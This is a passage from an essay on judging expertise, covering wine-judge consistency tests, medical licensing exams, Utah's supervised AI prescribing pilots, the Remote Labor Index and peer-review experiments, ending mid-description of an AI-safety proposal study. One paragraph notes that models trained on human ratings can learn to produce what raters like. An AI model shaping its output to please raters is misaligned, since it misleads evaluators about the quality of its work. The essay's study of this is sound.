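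Adding up scores also gives more influence to judges who use more of the scale. A judge whose marks run from 2 to 17 can move the totals much further than one whose marks run from 10 to 15. For that reason, Ashenfelter and Quandt, in *Analyzing a wine tasting statistically*, preferred to have each judge rank the wines. Stag's Leap still came first. Neal Hulkower later applied the Borda rule, which gives a wine a point for each wine a judge ranks below it. Château Haut-Brion won with the nine French judges, but Stag's Leap won if Spurrier and Gallagher's scores were included.

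Gergaud and colleagues also collected critics' ratings of later vintages of the same ten wines. Stag's Leap ranked eighth and beat the Californian average in only one of 27 years, while Haut-Brion ranked first. Either the 1976 judges overrated Stag's Leap or 1973 was an exceptional year for it. The later ratings cannot show which, because they cover other vintages. They are also expert opinions themselves, so they are not an independent check on the judges.

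A 2012 tasting in Princeton compared New Jersey wines with French ones, and both French judges preferred the New Jersey reds. But *The Judgment of Princeton and Other Articles* (2012) reports that the order of the wines was mostly statistically insignificant. Only the highest-ranked white and the lowest-ranked red differed significantly from the rest.

### Three glasses from one bottle

A surprising winner doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, because the wine may be that good. Robert Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, avoided that problem by testing whether judges rated the same wine consistently. From 2005 to 2008, each panel of four judges received a flight of 30 wines in which three glasses came from the same bottle. The competition tested 65 to 70 judges a year this way.

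About 10% of the judges rated all three glasses of the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% occasionally gave the same wine ratings ranging from bronze to gold. Hodgson also found that wine quality alone accounted for the awards of only about half of the panels, while other influences, such as differences between judges, affected the rest.

A winemaker who enters one wine and gets a bronze has therefore learned little about it. The test is also harder to dispute than the Paris result, because Hume's blameless differences of taste do not apply when the same person tastes the same wine again. Hurry might be a factor, though, since tasting 30 wines in a row leaves little time for the repeated attention that Hume recommended.

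Wine judges seem less reliable than other professionals who make hard judgments. In *Reliability and consensus of experienced wine judges*, Ashton (2018) compared them with professionals in medicine, clinical psychology, business, auditing, personnel management and meteorology. In every field, people agreed with their own earlier judgments more than with their colleagues'. Wine judges had lower agreement of both kinds, on average, and Ashton found little support for calling them experts. But individuals varied enormously in every field, so the average is a poor guide to how reliable a particular judge is.

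### The tasters' defence

Hodgson's judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. That fits the story of the cask, because a taint such as iron is something specific that a judge can detect, while excellence depends on how a judge weighs many qualities against one another. A competition could reasonably trust its judges to reject faulty wines and still doubt their choice of gold medallist.

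Tasters have done better in other tests. Gawell and Godden (2008), in *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, used hidden duplicates to test 571 people, mostly winemakers, over 15 years of an Australian training course. They called a taster reliable if the wines he scored high the first time also scored high the second time, even if all his marks had shifted by two points. Two thirds of the tasters were significantly reliable on red wines and half on whites. Most also gave the same wine similar marks both times while still distinguishing between wines, as measured by an index combining consistency with discrimination. Gawell and Godden suspect that colour helped with the reds. The tasters knew that someone was checking their consistency, but not which wines were duplicates.

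Combining the scores of three tasters made the marks for red wines more consistent, with a less clear gain for whites. The usual formula for this effect starts from r, the correlation between two single judges. The averages of two separate panels of k judges should then correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If r is 0.3, the scores of two panels of four correlate at 1.2 / 1.9, or 0.63, and those of two panels of ten at 0.81. The formula assumes that judges score independently. It also counts anything they share as signal, including errors, so a panel of Bredius's admirers would have received a high reliability score even if they all repeated his mistakes.

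*An Analysis of Wine Critic Consensus* found a moderately high correlation between the ratings of most pairs of American wine publications across 853 wines. The agreement was unrelated to whether a publication tasted blind, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because critics see the labels and know the same reputations.

Competition judges also vary in reliability. Bodington (2021), in *Rate the Raters*, examined 54 judges who had scored 2,811 wines. Most judges' scores correlated strongly and positively with their colleagues', but about 10% of judges could not be distinguished from someone assigning scores at random. Dropping those judges would be an easy way to improve the judging if the same people failed every time. *Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine* tested whether people who consistently scored three glasses of one wine, without knowing they were the same,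 were also reliable on five other wines of the same grape. They largely were for Sauvignon Blanc, but the evidence for Pinotage, a South African red, was slight.

### Experts who judge AI work by overall impression

A specialist who gives an AI system's report 8 out of 10 is acting much like a wine judge awarding a medal. Evaluators can apply Hodgson's test by including the same report three times without telling the specialist. They would need to reword it or wait some weeks between readings, since people remember a text more easily than the taste of a wine.

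Wine judges were more consistent in scoring bad wines than good ones. If the same holds for reports and computer programs, experts' impressions will become less useful as AI systems improve, because there will be less bad work to reject and more good answers to choose between. Larger panels would reduce the random part of the error.

They would not help against work that suits what the experts already expect. Van Meegeren studied what his judges hoped to find and painted it. Developers train many AI models partly on people's ratings, so a model can learn to produce what raters like without anyone intending to deceive them. Reference examples carry a risk too, as the *Emmaus* shows: if graders learn what good work looks like from AI answers that earlier graders approved, one early mistake can become the standard for the next round.

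Sancho's kinsmen convinced the doubters because they had named something that could be found in the cask. An expert who dislikes a program can likewise name an input on which it should fail, and anyone can then run the program on that input. If the output is correct, the expert may have disliked the method only because it was unfamiliar.

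## The view that institutions should vouch: examinations, licences and supervised practice

A patient who cannot assess a surgeon can still check whether the surgeon is licensed. A licence means that people who understand surgery have examined the surgeon and passed her, which is why Goldman grouped credentials with other appraisals by meta-experts. The patient still depends on the examiners having tested the right things and set a sensible pass mark.

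American doctors must earn a medical degree and pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three parts, called "steps". They also spend years treating patients under the supervision of senior doctors. A state board then uses this evidence to decide whether to license them, and anyone can look up its decision.

### Setting a pass mark

Marking a multiple-choice exam is easy, because the examiners wrote the answer key, but deciding how many right answers are enough to pass is harder. Many medical examiners, including those for USMLE Step 1 and for the British tests taken by many doctors from abroad, set the pass mark with a method named after the American psychologist William Angoff, according to *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* describes the procedure.

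1. Each judge on a panel of experts reads a question and imagines a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass.
2. The judge estimates the probability that this candidate will answer correctly. Judges who find this difficult imagine 100 such candidates and estimate how many would get it right.
3. The examiners average the judges' estimates for each question.
4. They add up the averages, and the total is the pass mark.

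Here is a made-up example with three judges and four questions.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The pass mark is 2.5 out of 4, which would be 125 on an exam of 200 similar questions. Judge A alone would have set it at 145 and judge C at 105. The judges agree about which questions are harder and differ only in how good they imagine a borderline candidate to be. Whether a candidate with 130 right answers passes therefore depends on which judge's standard the examiners use.

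Using twelve judges who differed as much as these three would reduce the standard error of the pass mark from 5.8 to 2.9 percentage points. But if the whole profession imagined too weak a candidate, the pass mark would still be too low.

Some specialists doubt that judges can make these estimates. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls it "practically impossible" to estimate how a minimally acceptable person would do on each question, and treats the pass mark as a policy decision rather than a mathematical one. A higher mark keeps out more incompetent candidates but also more competent ones, so somebody has to decide whether it is worse to pass an incompetent candidate or fail a competent one. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* accepts that there is no gold standard for checking the result.

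Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Standard setting anchor statements*, object to the question judges are asked under Angoff's method, because a hard test item lowers the pass mark even if it concerns a fatal drug interaction that every doctor should know about. They propose asking judges instead how important it is for a candidate to know the answer. Two panels, of seven and eight judges, tried both methods on the same two 100-question tests.

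### Do patients of high-scoring doctors live longer?

A licensing exam is valid if it reflects how well doctors treat patients. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, tested this with records from PHC4, the Pennsylvania agency that publishes the heart surgeons' report cards. The records covered 150,907 patients treated by 1,744 doctors in 170 hospitals from 2017 to 2019 for a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke or chronic lung disease. About 2.7% of the patients died in hospital.

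Each additional standard deviation in a doctor's USMLE score was associated with 6% lower odds of a patient's death (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%), after adjusting for the patient's age and illnesses and for features of the doctor and hospital. At a death rate of 2.7%, that means about 16 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients. This is a lot of people across a whole health system, but a patient choosing between two doctors would learn little from their scores. Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in mortality, compared with 12% for differences between hospitals.

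An earlier analysis by John Norcini and colleagues found a 5.5% reduction in the odds, but it used the same Pennsylvania data, so the two results are not independent. The newer study came from researchers at the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam and has an interest in its validity. High-scoring doctors may also differ from others in ways the records do not capture.

One adjustment was for where doctors had trained. Patients of doctors who had trained abroad had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates, about the same difference as three standard deviations of exam score. Foreign graduates who practise in America are a selected group, so this does not show that foreign medical schools are better. But on these figures, patients who relied on their own ideas about credentials would have been misled if they took an American degree as a sign of quality.

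The study cannot show whether the pass mark is in the right place, because all the doctors in it were licensed and there was nobody below the mark to compare them with. Its results support using the score to rank doctors who passed, but a licensing board uses it to decide who may practise. Testing the pass mark directly would mean letting people who had failed treat patients.

Evidence on board certification, a further credential that American specialists can earn, is less consistent. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* reviews a study of 101,251 Medicare patients with heart attacks, in which certified doctors were more likely to give the recommended drugs, but their patients were just as likely to die. Two other studies in the review found lower mortality among certified doctors' heart-attack patients. In the Pennsylvania data, the estimated effect of certification was fairly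 large, about 13% lower odds of death, but too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

Exams may be better at identifying doctors who get into trouble. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* links poor results in British postgraduate exams to later sanctions for misconduct or incompetence. That is closer to the main purpose of a licence, which is to keep bad doctors away from patients.

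### What a licence leaves out

Because a licence certifies only a minimum, a doctor who barely passed holds the same licence as the best doctor in the country. Publishing the scores would help a little, but two candidates who answer all 200 questions correctly get the same mark, even if one could have answered another thousand that the examiners did not know how to write. Such candidates are no problem for Angoff's panel, which only has to imagine someone at the bottom of the acceptable range. So an institution can accept a performer who is better than all its examiners without being able to tell how much better.

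Licences also keep people out of a profession. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that American doctors used licensing to limit their own numbers, which raised their fees. He preferred certification, under which anyone may offer treatment but only those who qualify may call themselves certified. A patient could learn as much about a doctor's skill from a certificate as from a licence. The argument for licensing is that some patients would not check for a certificate, or would choose a cheaper, unqualified practitioner.

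The complaint about restricted entry now comes up with AI. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company. Most of the state's rules are older than the technology, and according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a rule can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm it was meant to prevent. For example, a law that allows only licensed humans to prescribe excludes good AI systems as well as bad ones.

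### Giving an AI system a human exam

Language models have scored above the USMLE pass mark since about 2023, but people have not concluded from this that the models should run hospital wards. A written exam tests only a small part of a doctor's work. Scores predict the rest in people because the skills usually go together. A student who can name the treatment for pneumonia has almost always learned to notice when a patient is struggling to breathe, and can remember what a nurse told him the day before.

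If exam scores and performance in practice have a correlation of r, the best simple prediction for someone z standard deviations above average on the exam is

r × z

standard deviations above average in practice. With a correlation of 0.4, a candidate two standard deviations above average on the exam should be 0.8 above average on the ward. But the 0.4 comes from people who took the exam and then worked as doctors. It says nothing about a performer that learned to answer exam questions in some other way.

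In 2025, critics of using human tests on AI took this argument further. Psychologists base a test on a theory of human abilities and calibrate it on a human population. The critics argued that a language model's score therefore has no established meaning until someone validates the test on language models. The questions may also have been in the model's training data, and small changes in wording can alter its answers. The critics wanted new tests designed for AI.

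In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) explain why correlations found in humans might not hold in AI. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. Because there are so many goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, they don't think a single number can measure how intelligent something is. They contrast the familiar intelligence of humans, whose strengths and weaknesses other humans expect, with the "strange intelligence" of AI, which can combine superhuman insight with mistakes few people would make. A good score on an IQ test goes with some wider abilities "in one species", but they see no reason to assume it does in a machine.

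They make the same argument against dismissing AI because of its odd mistakes. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle and still be excellent at recognising most things, just as people who fall for optical illusions can still see well. KataGo also fits their description, because it plays Go at a superhuman level but misses a ring of stones that amateurs can see.

Exam scores can still tell us something about AI systems. Researchers can test how closely the scores track real work by comparing the two across many models. Models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on others, as the comparisons with arena votes and SepaRank showed. A failed exam can also show that a system is unfit for a specific job. For example, a system that gets drug interactions wrong in an exam should not be prescribing drugs, however intelligent it may be in other ways.

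A correlation between exam scores and job performance among models can show which of two models is likely to be the better doctor, but not that a model with a doctor's exam score will do a doctor's job. That inference still relies on the correlation among people. It is safer to give the system the job and look at the result.

### Judging samples of work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, most of them for paying clients on freelance platforms. The projects include video games, architectural drawings, product designs, animations and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours. Each AI system received the original instructions and files and had to produce the finished work.

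Evaluators then compared the AI's version with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as at least equally good. Detailed marking schemes had not worked, because a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. Three people evaluated each project, taking 11.4 minutes each on average, and the majority decided. An AI system's automation rate is the share of projects it completes to this standard.

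In October 2025 the best system, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and the other five ranged from 0.8% to 2.1%. Many failures were crude, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. These systems came from a period of rapid gains on tests of knowledge and reasoning, so anyone who judged them by their exam results would have expected much higher rates.

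Many of the failures were on tasks where a system had to check its own work by looking or listening, as in architecture and game development. Language models are known to be weak at this kind of checking. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image creation, report writing and simple programming. Mazeika and colleagues see this pattern as matching the models' measured skills, which supports the view that a detailed set of test scores is informative even when a single overall score misleads.

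Progress since then has been fast. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives an automation rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The original evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This doesn't show how well people can judge good work, because two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time by both rejecting nearly everything. The successes were still probably real, since random acceptances would seldom have won a majority. At an acceptance rate of 41.3%, random evaluators would agree only 52% of the time, so a new measurement of agreement would be much more informative. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the AI's work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators with more time.

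The evaluators also knew which version was the professional's. Labels on the abstract paintings shifted people's preferences, and this knowledge might have shifted the evaluators' judgments too, in either direction.

The automation rate counts a piece of work as a success if it is at least as good as a professional's, but it doesn't measure how much better the work is. Two systems that succeeded on all 240 projects would both score 100%, even if one did far better work than the other. A client also can't use a rate of 41.3% to decide whether to accept a particular floor plan.

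The index has a second scale that could measure larger gaps. Evaluators compare two AI versions of the same project and say which is closer to acceptable or, if both are acceptable, which is better. These choices produce Elo-style ratings, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. Manus started at 509, and a system could score far above 1,000. But these comparisons were harder. Evaluators agreed on the verdict (one version, the other or a tie) 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, though they rarely picked opposite winners. Once both versions are better than anything the evaluators could have made, the rating depends on whether they can still tell which is better.

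The choice of projects also limits the results. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client, work done in a team, and work whose value only becomes clear later, such as improving a website's position in search results. A doctor's work has all three features.

### Learning to prescribe under supervision

Hospitals let new doctors treat patients under a senior doctor's supervision, which is reduced as they improve. Utah is trying a similar arrangement with an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. The company announced the pilot on 5 October 2026 and describes it as the first in which a US state has authorised an AI to issue initial prescriptions.

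An adult in Utah fills in a questionnaire and uses a phone to scan their face from five angles. The system then chooses from a fixed list of creams and gels. It may not prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne. Doctors' supervision loosens in three stages.

| Stage | Patients | Doctors' role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors must approve each prescription before it goes out |
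| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a sample of at least 10% each month |

These details come from the state office and *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026). Press accounts vary on the last stage, which *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) and *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describe as a weekly sample. To move up a stage, the system needs at least 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. A serious adverse event at any stage brings back full review by doctors.

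These numbers are large enough to reveal a dangerous system but too small to rule out rare harms. If 100 patients come to no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3%, since at that rate all 100 would escape harm about one time in 20. After 500 patients without serious harm, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 0.6%. In the third stage, if ten of a month's 1,000 prescriptions are wrong, a 10% sample will miss all ten about 35% of the time, although doctors also review every reported side effect. These risks may be reasonable for acne creams, but they would not be for heart drugs.

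The 95% target has a different weakness because it treats the doctors' choices as correct. Suppose each patient has one best treatment, the AI always chooses it, and doctors choose it 93% of the time. The AI will agree with the doctors in 93% of cases and fail to advance. A system that copied all the doctors' mistakes would pass with 100%. Manheim described the same problem when grandmasters grade chess programs.

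Doctors can also agree too easily. ASCO AI in Oncology reports the company's claim that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. A doctor who sees a plausible recommendation may approve it, whether or not it is right, without working out what she would have prescribed. Doctors' agreement would be better evidence if they wrote their own prescriptions before seeing the AI's. It still wouldn't show whether the patients' skin improves, which a clinical trial could test.

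An earlier Utah pilot shows that the institutions meant to vouch for a performer may disagree. The state agreed to a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy dates the pilot from October 2025 to October 2026. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April 2026 that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that patients were already safe because a doctor was checking every renewal. A patient who relies on institutions would have had to decide whether to trust the doctors on the board or the officials running the pilot.

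The state originally let the Doctronic system advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now requires 250 in each group of drugs. This is a sensible response to strange intelligence, since a good record with one group of drugs may not predict performance with another.

*Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the board, reports that clinicians agreed with the Doctronic system about as often as they agreed with one another. This is good evidence that the system's decisions resemble a typical clinician's, but it could not show that they were better.

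Utah has not given either system a credential. Its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) states that the state does not endorse the acne pilot, and it forbids the company to imply otherwise in its advertising. Each prescription goes out under a human doctor's licence. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the state has nonetheless crossed a threshold by "giving something that is not human a medical license" (quoted in PYMNTS, *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*).

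Utah officials have suggested to the board that AI systems might one day earn a licence through a "digital residency". In one respect this could work better than a human residency, because every copy of a model is the same, so a record built up with a few hundred patients applies to all of them. But the copies would also share any mistake the supervisors missed. A company could also replace its model within days of the residency ending, and the record would then describe a system that no longer treats patients.

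## The view that peers should read the work: journal refereeing

Examiners can write an answer key for a medical exam, but a scientific journal has none for a new discovery. Its editor sends the paper to a few specialists in the subject, called referees or peer reviewers, who read it and advise whether to publish. Most referees are unpaid. Large computer science conferences choose their papers in much the same way.

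A referee can judge a paper without being as good as its author. A chemist who would never have thought of an experiment can still follow its description and notice that it lacks a control group. In Goldman's terms, much of a paper's argument is esoteric to the public but exoteric to a colleague. Several referees should also catch more mistakes than one would. If each of three referees has a 40% chance of spotting a mistake, and they read independently, there is a 78% chance that at least one will spot it.

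Editors ask referees to find mistakes, keep weak papers out and pick the best of what remains. Experiments suggest that referees do some of these jobs much better than others.

### Planted errors

The BMJ, a general medical journal, has tested its referees by putting mistakes into papers. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues reported adding eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had accepted and sending it to 420 referees. The 221 who replied commented on two of the eight, on average. One in ten found four or more, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from the referees nor asking referees to sign their reports made a difference to how many they found.

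Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a larger trial with 607 BMJ referees. Each referee received three papers over several months, each containing nine major and five minor errors. Referees found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

Some of the referees attended a workshop or worked through a training package between the first two papers. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) found in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* that these two groups spotted about three major errors in the second paper, against 2.13 for untrained referees. Six months later the advantage had gone. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of referee training and concluded that training may slightly improve how well referees detect errors.

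If all nine errors were equally easy to see, three independent referees who each found 2.58 on average would together find 5.7. But some errors are more obvious than others. Referees most often caught biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. Suppose 80% of referees see each of two conspicuous errors, and only 14% see each of the other seven. One referee still finds 2.58 on average, but three together find only 4.5, because the second and third mostly repeat what the first said.

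These low counts make referees look worse than they are. A referee who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. Among referees who recommended rejecting a paper, more than 60% noticed the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. And 76% of the untrained referees advised rejecting the second paper, although they found barely a quarter of its major errors. They could evidently tell that a paper was bad without being able to say everything wrong with it. But the BMJ rejects most of what it receives, so some of these referees might have advised against a sound paper too.

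### Refereeing the same paper twice

Planting errors in a paper lets an editor check whether referees catch them. Without planted errors, an editor can still test whether a second set of referees would reach the same verdict, much as wine competitions check judges' consistency by serving them the same wine more than once without telling them.

*Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (1982) describes the most notorious test of journal refereeing. Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci chose 12 articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments, one from each of 12 leading journals. They replaced the authors' names and universities with invented ones and sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and referees who handled the articles recognised one. The other nine articles went through review again, and the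 journals rejected eight. The referees mostly complained of serious flaws in the methods, not of a lack of novelty.

The experiment is good evidence that acceptance by one of these journals was a poor guide to what the same journal would decide next time. It is much weaker evidence about why the journals rejected the articles, though many readers took it as proof of prejudice against unknown universities. The journals rejected about 80% of everything they received. If they had drawn lots at that rate, they would have turned down at least eight of the nine articles 44% of the time. The experiment also had no comparison group of articles resubmitted under their famous authors' names, which the referees would probably have recognised.

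Referees of the same paper normally show low agreement. In 2010 Lutz Bornmann and colleagues combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average correlation of 0.34 between referees' ratings of the same paper. On another common measure, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.17. Larger studies tended to report lower figures, so the true level of agreement may be even lower.

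The best evidence about whole decisions comes from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In 2014 its organisers had two separate committees review about a tenth of the submitted papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large, and described it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They duplicated randomly chosen papers, gave each copy its own referees and chairs, and didn't tell the committees.

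| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers reviewed by two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Share on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half the programme would have changed if the 2014 conference had run its review again. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) estimate that roughly 38% to 62% of accepted papers would have survived a second review. They had organised the conference, and before seeing the results, one had predicted disagreement on 25% of papers and the other on 20%.

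The two committees' average scores in 2021 had a correlation of 0.58 before any discussion. Bornmann's figure for the correlation between individual referees is 0.34, which the formula for panels of wine judges converts to 0.61 for two panels of three. NeurIPS referees therefore seem about as consistent as referees elsewhere, and the conference's growth did not make its decisions noticeably noisier.

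### Rejecting weak papers and picking the best

The two committees disagreed most about which papers were best. NeurIPS selects a few accepted papers for talks or special mention. Of the 882 duplicated papers, one committee selected 29 and the other 25, but they agreed on only three, when chance alone would have produced about one. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices. But accepting more papers would not have made the decisions much less arbitrary.

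Cortes and Lawrence then tested whether the 2014 scores had predicted how often other researchers cited each paper in the seven years after the conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between referees' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded that the referees had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

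"Good" overstates a correlation of 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The most cited of the rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. But the comparison may be unfair to the referees. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation smaller. Another 584 rejected papers could not be found, and if most of them were so weak that their authors gave up, the figures understate how well the referees spotted bad work. Citations are also a doubtful measure of quality, since researchers cite papers for being useful, fashionable or easy to read. Among the accepted papers, the best predictor of citations was the referees' confidence in their own reviews (a correlation of 0.25), perhaps because clear papers make referees more confident and are also easier to cite.

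### Whose name is on the paper

NeurIPS hides authors' names from referees, so reputation is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement there. Many journals don't hide them. In 2022 Jürgen Huber and colleagues published a test of how authors' names affect reviews, using a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, who had shared the Nobel prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known early-career researcher. Huber's team invited more than 3,300 researchers to referee it, and over 500 wrote reports. Some saw only Smith's name on the paper, some only Inoua's and some no name.

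| Author shown | Referees who advised rejection |
| --- | --- |
| Smith | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Inoua | 65% |

A laureate's name is some evidence of quality, but an editor can already see the name, so a referee who relies on it adds no more than the surgeon who endorses whatever his colleague says. The experiment used a single paper, so the gap could be smaller for work that is more obviously good or bad. Still, the result makes it more plausible that prejudice partly explains what happened to Peters and Ceci's resubmitted articles.

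### Why referees might be right to disagree

An editor who sends a drug trial to a statistician and a heart specialist wants them to look for different things. If the statistician finds a fatal error in the analysis and the specialist likes the medicine, their verdicts conflict, but the editor has learned what she needs to know. Two statisticians would agree more often, but the review would be worse.

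Something like this happened in some of the split decisions at NeurIPS in 2021, when one committee found an incorrect proof, a flaw in the methods or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The organisers eventually rejected four papers that one committee had wanted to accept, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. But different expertise doesn't explain most of the disagreement. The organisers surveyed the chairs of committees that had disagreed, and in 48% of the answers the chair said that the paper could have gone either way. In 45%, the chair still stood by the committee's decision, and in only 7% did the chair concede that the other committee had been right.

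Cortes and Lawrence defend some inconsistency for another reason. Two committees that accepted the papers with the longest lists of references would agree perfectly and both be wrong. Referees will make mistakes anyway, and it is better that they make different ones, because an author whose unusual paper meets an unsympathetic committee can then try again elsewhere. At least 427 of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in journals or at other conferences. Trying again helps an unusual paper only if the next committee doesn't share the first one's prejudice.

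There may also be no correct ranking of papers for referees to find. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers asked authors to rank their own submissions. About a third of the time, co-authors disagreed about which of two joint papers was better, even though they knew those papers as well as anyone.

Refereeing can improve a paper even if it ranks papers badly. In 1994 Steven Goodman and colleagues had experts rate 111 papers before and after review and editing at the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, without knowing which version they were reading. Scores rose on 33 of 34 aspects of quality. Most gains were modest, and the largest were in how papers discussed their limitations and how far they generalised. The study can't separate the referees' contribution from the editors', but it measured a benefit that the duplicate-committee experiments did not measure.

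### More papers, and machines to write and read them

Refereeing depends on donated time. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, a project that tests AI reviews against experts' reviews, cites an estimate that refereeing uses perhaps $1.5 billion worth of time a year in the United States alone. AI makes papers easier to write without giving referees more time to review them.

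The strain is already visible at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals have refereed them. Its moderators check that each paper is genuine research on a suitable subject, but they don't referee it. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, describing the cap as a stopgap response to AI. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, says that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported in November that submissions had risen again in October, to 42,152. A cap like this limits quantity because quantity is easy to measure, so it delays a productive researcher's third good paper but doesn't stop anyone from submitting two thin ones.

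Noisy decisions reward people who submit a lot. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. An author with ten such papers would have an 80% chance of getting at least one accepted on a second try. Very bad papers would do worse, because the 14.9% includes many borderline cases, but an AI system can produce far more than ten papers.

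AI-written papers have already passed review. In 2025 the company Sakana AI, with the organisers' permission, submitted three papers written entirely by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conferences do. Later that year another company, Intology, got a paper by its system Zochi into the main programme of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. In both cases, referees took an AI system's paper for competent research. Given how often committees disagree, one acceptance is weak evidence of a particular paper's quality.

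Referees also use AI. Nature reported in November 2025 that Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, had screened 75,800 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference and classed 21% as entirely AI-generated. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) estimated that at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024 had involved AI, and that receiving such a review raised a borderline paper's chance of acceptance by 4.9 percentage points. If many referees consult the same model, an editor who receives three reports may be reading the same opinion three times rather than three independent ones.

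AI can also help human referees do their job better. In a randomised trial at ICLR in 2025, an AI system read about 20,000 reviews and pointed out where the referees had been vague or had apparently misunderstood the paper. Twenty-seven percent of the referees who received such comments revised their reviews. The referees still had to read the papers themselves.

### Can AI models choose between research proposals?

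In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested AI models on a referee's hardest job, picking the better of two ideas. The ideas were proposals for research on AI safety, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so there were no results to compare, and Baig and colleagues checked the models' picks against experts' preferences instead.

1. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety.
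2. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers reading each proposal.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart while feeling strongly confident about both. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

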